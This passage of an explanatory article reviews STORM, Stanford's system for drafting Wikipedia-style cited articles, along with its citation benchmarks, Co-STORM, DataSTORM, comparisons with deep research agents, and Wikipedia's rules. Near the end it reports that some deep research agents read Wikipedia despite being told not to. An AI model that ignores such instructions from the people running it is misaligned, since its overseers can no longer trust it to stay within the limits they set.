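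| Yu and colleagues, WikiStart | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 66.5% |

The judge and the search results changed along with the model, so the drop on FreshWiki does not mean that GPT-4o cites less accurately than GPT-4. Part of the shortfall comes from sentences without citations. Yu and colleagues found that 90.65% of STORM's sentences on FreshWiki had a citation. If the uncited sentences count as unsupported, roughly 85% of the cited ones had adequate support.

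Comparisons within their study are more reliable. Their simpler RAG baseline had a higher recall than STORM on FreshWiki (82.29%) but a lower precision (70.92%). The baseline looked for citations after writing, so it could search for support for each finished sentence, which may explain its higher recall. Yu and colleagues favor separating writing from citing for a different reason. On WikiStart, the share of sentences with a citation rose slightly for both systems that cite afterwards and fell by 4.56 points for STORM. However, a citation found afterwards shows only that a source agrees with the sentence, not that the model used it.

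STORM's citation scores were more than 9 points lower on WikiStart, whose topics have less material online, than on FreshWiki. The baseline's recall dropped by about as much. The researchers' own system, which first breaks web pages into single facts and builds the outline from them, lost only about 3 points of recall. Having less source material therefore hurts citations, but how a system organizes it also matters.

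Motetti and colleagues ran STORM with the model DeepSeek-V3 on nine computing topics. Their own system, Wyvern, had a citation recall of 73.79%, 21.5 percentage points higher than STORM's, so STORM's was about 52%. Nine reports are a small sample, and the researchers counted claims instead of sentences. To check their method, they compared a model's judgments of 60 claims with human judgments, and the two agreed in 93% of cases.

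After writing, Wyvern splits the text into claims, compares each with its sources, and corrects or deletes those without support. This step, which STORM lacks, raised Wyvern's recall from 60.92% to 73.79% and accounts for more than half of its lead over STORM.

STORM did worst in a test far from its original purpose. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave each system the abstract of a recent computer science paper and asked for a "related work" section, the part of a paper that reviews earlier research. The test used 63 papers and allowed searches only on arXiv, a repository of research papers. STORM, running on Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, had a citation precision of 23.8%. This is very low, especially as the benchmark accepts a citation that supports even one claim in the sentence.

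Patel and colleagues measure claim coverage instead of recall. This is the share of sentences whose claims all have support. They also accept sources cited in the sentence before or after, and they treat the abstract as a source. STORM scored 58.6%. These generous rules may explain why it scored so much higher on coverage than on precision, since a sentence that restates the abstract counts as supported even if its own citation is irrelevant.

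The weak model was not the only cause, because Patel and colleagues' own pipeline reached 67.4% precision and 85.1% coverage with the same Llama model. Their pipeline has a language model discard irrelevant search results and rank the rest before writing. STORM's source filter does not check relevance, which also let the wrong councils into Bayer's article.

### How deep research agents compare

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and return long reports with citations. They are newer than STORM and often write better reports, but their citations are not consistently better. Patel and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent on the same task, with GPT-4o again judging the citations.

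| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|
| STORM (Llama 4 Scout) | 23.8% | 58.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 39.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 with a search tool | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Patel and colleagues' pipeline (GPT-4.1 and Claude) | 94.4% | 89.5% |

OpenAI's agent had the best overall score in the benchmark, which also covers organization, content and choice of sources, but nearby citations fully supported few of its sentences. The much simpler Claude setup, a model with a search tool, did far better on both citation measures. These percentages can't be compared with the FreshWiki scores because the task, the judge and the definitions were different.

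Some agents also cite pages that probably never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in reports from ten commercial systems. They classed a dead address as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, OpenAI's deep research agent hallucinated 3.5% of its addresses and Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, hallucinated 13.3%. The eight ordinary models with web search averaged 4.8%. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

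Including pages that had gone offline, 10.1% of the OpenAI agent's links and 18.5% of the Google agent's were dead. Google's agent also cited the most web addresses, about 113 per question, so a long reference list is not evidence that the references were chosen carefully.

Dead links are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking addresses, and the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. A much smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the pages behind working links supported the sentences that cited them. These results also may not hold for current agents, since both deep research agents date from 2025.

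### The case for judging STORM as a pre-writing tool

Shao and colleagues state that their work on STORM focuses on pre-writing and "does not optimize generating text with citations". The automatic tests in their later paper on Co-STORM, *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (2024), graded reports on relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. They also counted how many different web addresses the answers cited, which measures the variety of sources but not whether those sources support the answers.

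This is a fair reply to much of the criticism. Careless paraphrases arise mainly when the model writes the article, and someone who wants only an outline and a reading list can ignore its sentences. Wyvern's results suggest that developers could also fix many of these errors by adding a step that checks the finished article.

The reply is weaker when the problem is with the sources themselves. STORM finds its sources during pre-writing, and at that stage it collected pages about the wrong councils and missed the research on engineers. A person who uses the reading list must still open each page to check that it is about the right subject and comes from someone worth citing. On a specialized topic, they may also have to find the most important literature themselves.

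## What happened after STORM was released?

The STORM preprint gave enough detail, including the prompts, for outsiders to rebuild the system. LangChain, which makes a well-known framework for building software on language models, did so in February 2024. Bayer notes that this version came out shortly before the Stanford team's own code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the team's repository to 24 March 2024. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code.

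### The code and the demo

In April 2024, the authors reorganized STORM's code so that developers could swap in other models and search engines. In July, they turned it into an installable Python package and let users supply their own documents as sources. Version 1.0.0, released in September, added Co-STORM, which lets a person join the conversation. In January 2025, version 1.1.0 added support for litellm, a library that connects a program to models from many companies.

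That was the last major update the authors announced. The code was last changed on 30 September 2025, according to beam's *Is stanford-oval/storm still actively maintained?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks open-source AI projects. In May 2026 the site rated the project "dying", and in early October beam's *stanford-oval/storm* still listed the last change as a year old. The code remains available, but nobody appears to be maintaining it. STORM depends on other companies' models and search services, so it can break when they change.

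Interest in the code has lasted longer than work on it. The repository had 24,212 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in May 2025 and about 31,000 in October 2026. The Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab still listed STORM first among the pinned projects on its GitHub page in May 2026.

Most people probably met STORM through the free public demo. One of the authors told a Wikipedia meetup in San Francisco on 11 July 2024 that about 10,000 people had signed up. By May 2025, the authors' notes gave the figure as "more than 70,000 people". Both numbers count people who tried the demo, and far fewer may have found it useful enough to return.

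It is unclear whether the demo still worked in late 2026. *STORM / Co-STORM* (2026), a catalogue entry scored on 18 May 2026, lists a "live research preview with 70k+ users". The wording closely matches the authors' own notes, so the reviewer may have copied it without opening the site.

### The half-cent article

The demo was free because Microsoft donated computing credits, but anyone running the code had to pay for the models and searches. One of STORM's authors had estimated a cost of 84 cents an article, and Bayer spent about that much using LangChain's version.

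That July, *Write a Wikipedia-style article draft in a few minutes* (Buntz, 2024), published in the trade magazine *R&D World*, reported a far lower cost of $0.005 for an article on double descent. (In double descent, a machine learning model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows.) Bayer suspected that free credits from OpenAI might explain the price.

More likely, Buntz ran a different program. The code printed in the article installs and runs GPT Researcher, a separate open-source project, and never calls STORM. The half-cent figure therefore can't be compared with the 84 cents, and Buntz's complaint that later tests on narrower topics produced some invented sources isn't evidence against STORM.

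The choice of topic would have made it a weak test anyway. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues pointed out in *The Signpost* (*Portland pol profile paid for from public purse*) that Wikipedia already had an article on double descent for the program to draw on. The generated article lists that page among its references. Shao and colleagues had excluded the existing Wikipedia article on each topic from their own experiments to prevent this.

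### Co-STORM

STORM's users type in a topic and wait for a report, and they can't redirect STORM's simulated conversation if it gets dull. In *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, Jiang, Shao and three colleagues describe Co-STORM, which they designed to let users join the conversation and steer it. They modeled it on how children learn by listening to adults talk and sometimes interrupting.

Co-STORM first searches for background on the topic, then prompts a model to propose three experts. For AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, the model proposed an AI expert, a geneticist and a molecular biologist. Searching first should help Co-STORM avoid mistakes like confusing the album *Vultures 1* with the birds, as STORM did.

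Each expert speaks once to open the discussion, and then they take turns. On each turn, the model chooses whether the expert should ask a new question, request more information, give an answer or add details to an earlier one. For an answer or added details, the program searches the web and the model writes a reply with citations. A final prompt makes the reply more conversational.

The researchers found that experts left to themselves kept adding details, so the discussion became repetitive and narrow. After two answering turns in a row, a moderator therefore steps in with a question. The question comes from material that the searches returned but no expert has cited. Co-STORM ranks each of these sources by a score:

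score = (similarity to the topic)^*α* × (1 − similarity to the question that found it)^(1 − *α*)

With *α* set to 0.5, as in the experiments, the score is the square root of the product of the two factors. For example, an expert might have searched for how accurate AlphaFold 3 is.

- A page about its accuracy has a similarity of 0.8 to the topic and 0.9 to the question, so it scores √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28.
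- A page about laboratories that use it to design drugs has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, so it scores √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75.
- An unrelated page, with 0.1 for both, scores √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30.

In the paper's example discussion, the moderator brought up self-driving laboratories, which nobody had asked about. The page about laboratories ranked highest because it was relevant to the topic but didn't answer the question already asked.

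The user can speak at any point. Co-STORM then searches for information on what they said and picks a new set of suitable experts to continue the discussion. In the AlphaFold 3 discussion, the user asked first about applications and later about the economic impact.

Meanwhile, the program files each piece of information in a mind map, a tree of topics and subtopics shown to the user. When a topic holds more than ten pieces, the model divides it into subtopics. The finished tree becomes the outline of a cited report, so the user's interruptions affect the report's structure as well as its content.

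The researchers took 111 citations from FreshWiki articles and tested whether Co-STORM could put each one back in its original section. It chose the exact place for 39% of citations from top-level sections and 52% of those from second-level sections, compared with 3% and 8% for a language model choosing alone. Many of the other placements may still have been sensible, since an article can often use a source in more than one section.

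### Did Co-STORM help people?

The researchers first tested Co-STORM with a language model playing the user. They compared it with a RAG chatbot and with a version of STORM that wrote a report and then answered questions about it. Each system had 30 searches. On a five-point scale, Co-STORM's reports scored higher than those of the STORM version for depth (3.77 against 3.43) and novelty (3.05 against 2.50). Its leads on relevance and breadth were not statistically significant.

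Removing the moderator cut the depth score from 3.77 to 3.41. Replacing the three experts with one left the depth score unchanged and lowered the other report grades only slightly. This fits the earlier results for STORM, where removing the perspectives did much less damage than removing the conversations. In both systems, most of the benefit seems to come from asking new questions in response to what a search has found, and little from having several characters ask them.

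For the human study, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers online and randomly split them into two groups. One group compared Co-STORM with Google Search, and the other compared it with the RAG chatbot. Each person researched two topics from the same field, one with each system, and the researchers varied which system came first. They excluded one person in the chatbot group who left no usage record.

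Overall, seven of ten participants (70%) preferred Co-STORM to the search engine, and seven of nine (78%) preferred it to the chatbot. The participants also rated each system from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Google Search | Co-STORM | *p*-value | RAG chatbot | Co-STORM | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.90 | 4.00 | 0.758 | 3.89 | 4.22 | 0.081 |
| Breadth | 3.60 | 4.10 | 0.096 | 3.11 | 4.22 | 0.013 |
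| Depth | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.081 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 0.069 |
| Serendipity | 2.70 | 3.90 | 0.030 | 2.78 | 3.78 | 0.009 |

Serendipity here means finding aspects of the topic that the person hadn't thought of, which is Co-STORM's purpose. It is also the only criterion with a *p*-value below 0.05 in both groups. A strict correction for eight comparisons would require a value below about 0.006, and none of them meets it. The pattern is encouraging, but the groups were very small and the participants knew which system they were using. They rated their own experience, and the researchers didn't test what they had learned. No one in the study used the original STORM, so the results don't show whether people prefer joining the conversation to just reading the report.

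Four of the 19 participants thought the chatbot followed instructions better than Co-STORM when they had a clear goal, and wanted Co-STORM to be more concise in such cases. This drawback follows from Co-STORM's design, because a moderator that changes the subject is less useful to someone who knows exactly what to ask.

### What demo users asked for

The topics for the automatic tests came from the STORM demo, which asked users for a topic and their purpose. When the researchers built their WildSeek dataset, 8,777 people had used the site and submitted 6,608 different pairs of topic and purpose. The researchers cut these to 100 across 24 categories.

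The published examples of user requests are more like research assignments than encyclopedia entries. One user wanted to know whether NMN supplements slow aging in humans. Another asked how a shared trading currency could eliminate transaction costs and raise GDP among its members. The second request assumes the currency would work, so a system that follows the user's goal may look only for supporting evidence.

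The cases in WildSeek show that people brought STORM questions for which a neutral, Wikipedia-style overview may not be the best answer. The researchers chose the 100 cases for variety and removed requests they judged trivial, so the cases don't indicate which subjects were most popular.

### From web pages to databases

In April 2026, the Stanford group published *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that researches large databases as well as the web. Yucheng Jiang and Monica Lam worked on both this system and the original STORM.

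DataSTORM first runs Co-STORM to get a short report on the topic from the web. A planner agent uses this report to generate questions, and an executor agent turns them into database queries. The executor also returns simple statistics, such as the highest and most frequent values, which may reveal a pattern that the planner's questions didn't cover. After a few rounds, the model proposes a central thesis, which it revises as more evidence comes in. Before finishing the report, DataSTORM checks each section against its sources and rewrites unsupported claims, much as Wyvern does.

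On InsightBench, a set of 100 business data problems, DataSTORM recovered 61.9% of the expected findings with GPT-4o as the judge. The previous best system, AgentPoirot, recovered 47.1% using the same underlying model, GPT-5. With a Qwen model as judge, the scores were 69.3% and 49.9%. This second gap is 19.4 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 39%, though the abstract calls it a "19.4% relative improvement".

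The benchmark has faults. Liu and colleagues examined 20 expected findings that DataSTORM had only partly matched and attributed 45% of the mismatches to errors in the benchmark's answers. They also built a test from a database of over 1.6 million entries on armed conflicts and protests, and DataSTORM beat OpenAI's deep research agent on it in both automatic and expert evaluations. The OpenAI agent took only 23.3% of its findings from the database, so DataSTORM's advantage may not carry over to ordinary web research.

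### STORM and deep research agents

Liu and colleagues list STORM and Co-STORM as examples of deep research agents. If STORM counts as one, it was an early one, since it was searching the web and writing long cited reports in early 2024, before OpenAI released its agent in 2025. The commercial agents are not necessarily based on STORM, though, and they work differently. STORM goes through the same stages for every topic, whereas the commercial agents plan their own steps and can change the plan as they work. Some models have also been trained specifically for deep research, which STORM's developers never did.

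Wang and colleagues describe FreshWiki as an early dataset that lacks detailed criteria for judging modern agents. Their Wiki Live Challenge, published in February 2026, gives agents the task STORM was built for and compares the results with Wikipedia's Good Articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the agent's article or the human one is better on each of 39 writing criteria. Two other scores measure the share of the Wikipedia article's facts that the agent found and the share of the agent's cited statements that the sources support. The table shows five of the eleven agents, with all scores in percent.

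| Agent | Writing criteria won | Wikipedia facts found | Cited statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3 | 28.8 | 67.0 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | 53.6 | 21.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1 | 25.1 | 57.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4 | 29.2 | 28.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between agents and human editors. They are clearly right about facts, since no agent found even a third of those in the Wikipedia articles. On parasitic ants, for example, the agents covered the general definitions but missed specifics such as gene counts. On writing, the best two agents' articles beat ones that had passed human review on more than half of the criteria. The judge was a Gemini model and may favor other Gemini models, but it agreed with human annotators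 on 84% of 390 decisions, and the second-best agent used GPT-5.

Wang and colleagues told the agents not to read Wikipedia, but some did anyway. About 34% of the statements in Perplexity's articles and 23% in Gemini 3 Pro's cited the Wikipedia page that the article was supposed to match. The researchers removed these statements before counting the facts found. The tests date from December 2025 and did not include STORM, so they don't show how STORM would compare or what the newest agents can do.

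### Wikipedia's rules

The Stanford researchers labelled STORM as not for publication on Wikipedia, and the site has since restricted model-written text. In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a policy that lets editors nominate suspected model-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. During the debate, one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In March 2026, the community prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The two exceptions are using a model to copyedit one's own writing and using machine translation for articles from Wikipedia in another language.

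Neither exception covers a STORM article. An editor who pasted one in and then corrected it would probably still break the rule, because a model would have generated the text. But the rule applies to what goes into the article, so editors can still use a model for research. The Wiki Education Foundation also warns against pasting in model-written text, but in its training it encourages editors to use AI to spot gaps in articles and find sources. All ten editors in the original STORM study thought the system could give them similar help before they started writing.
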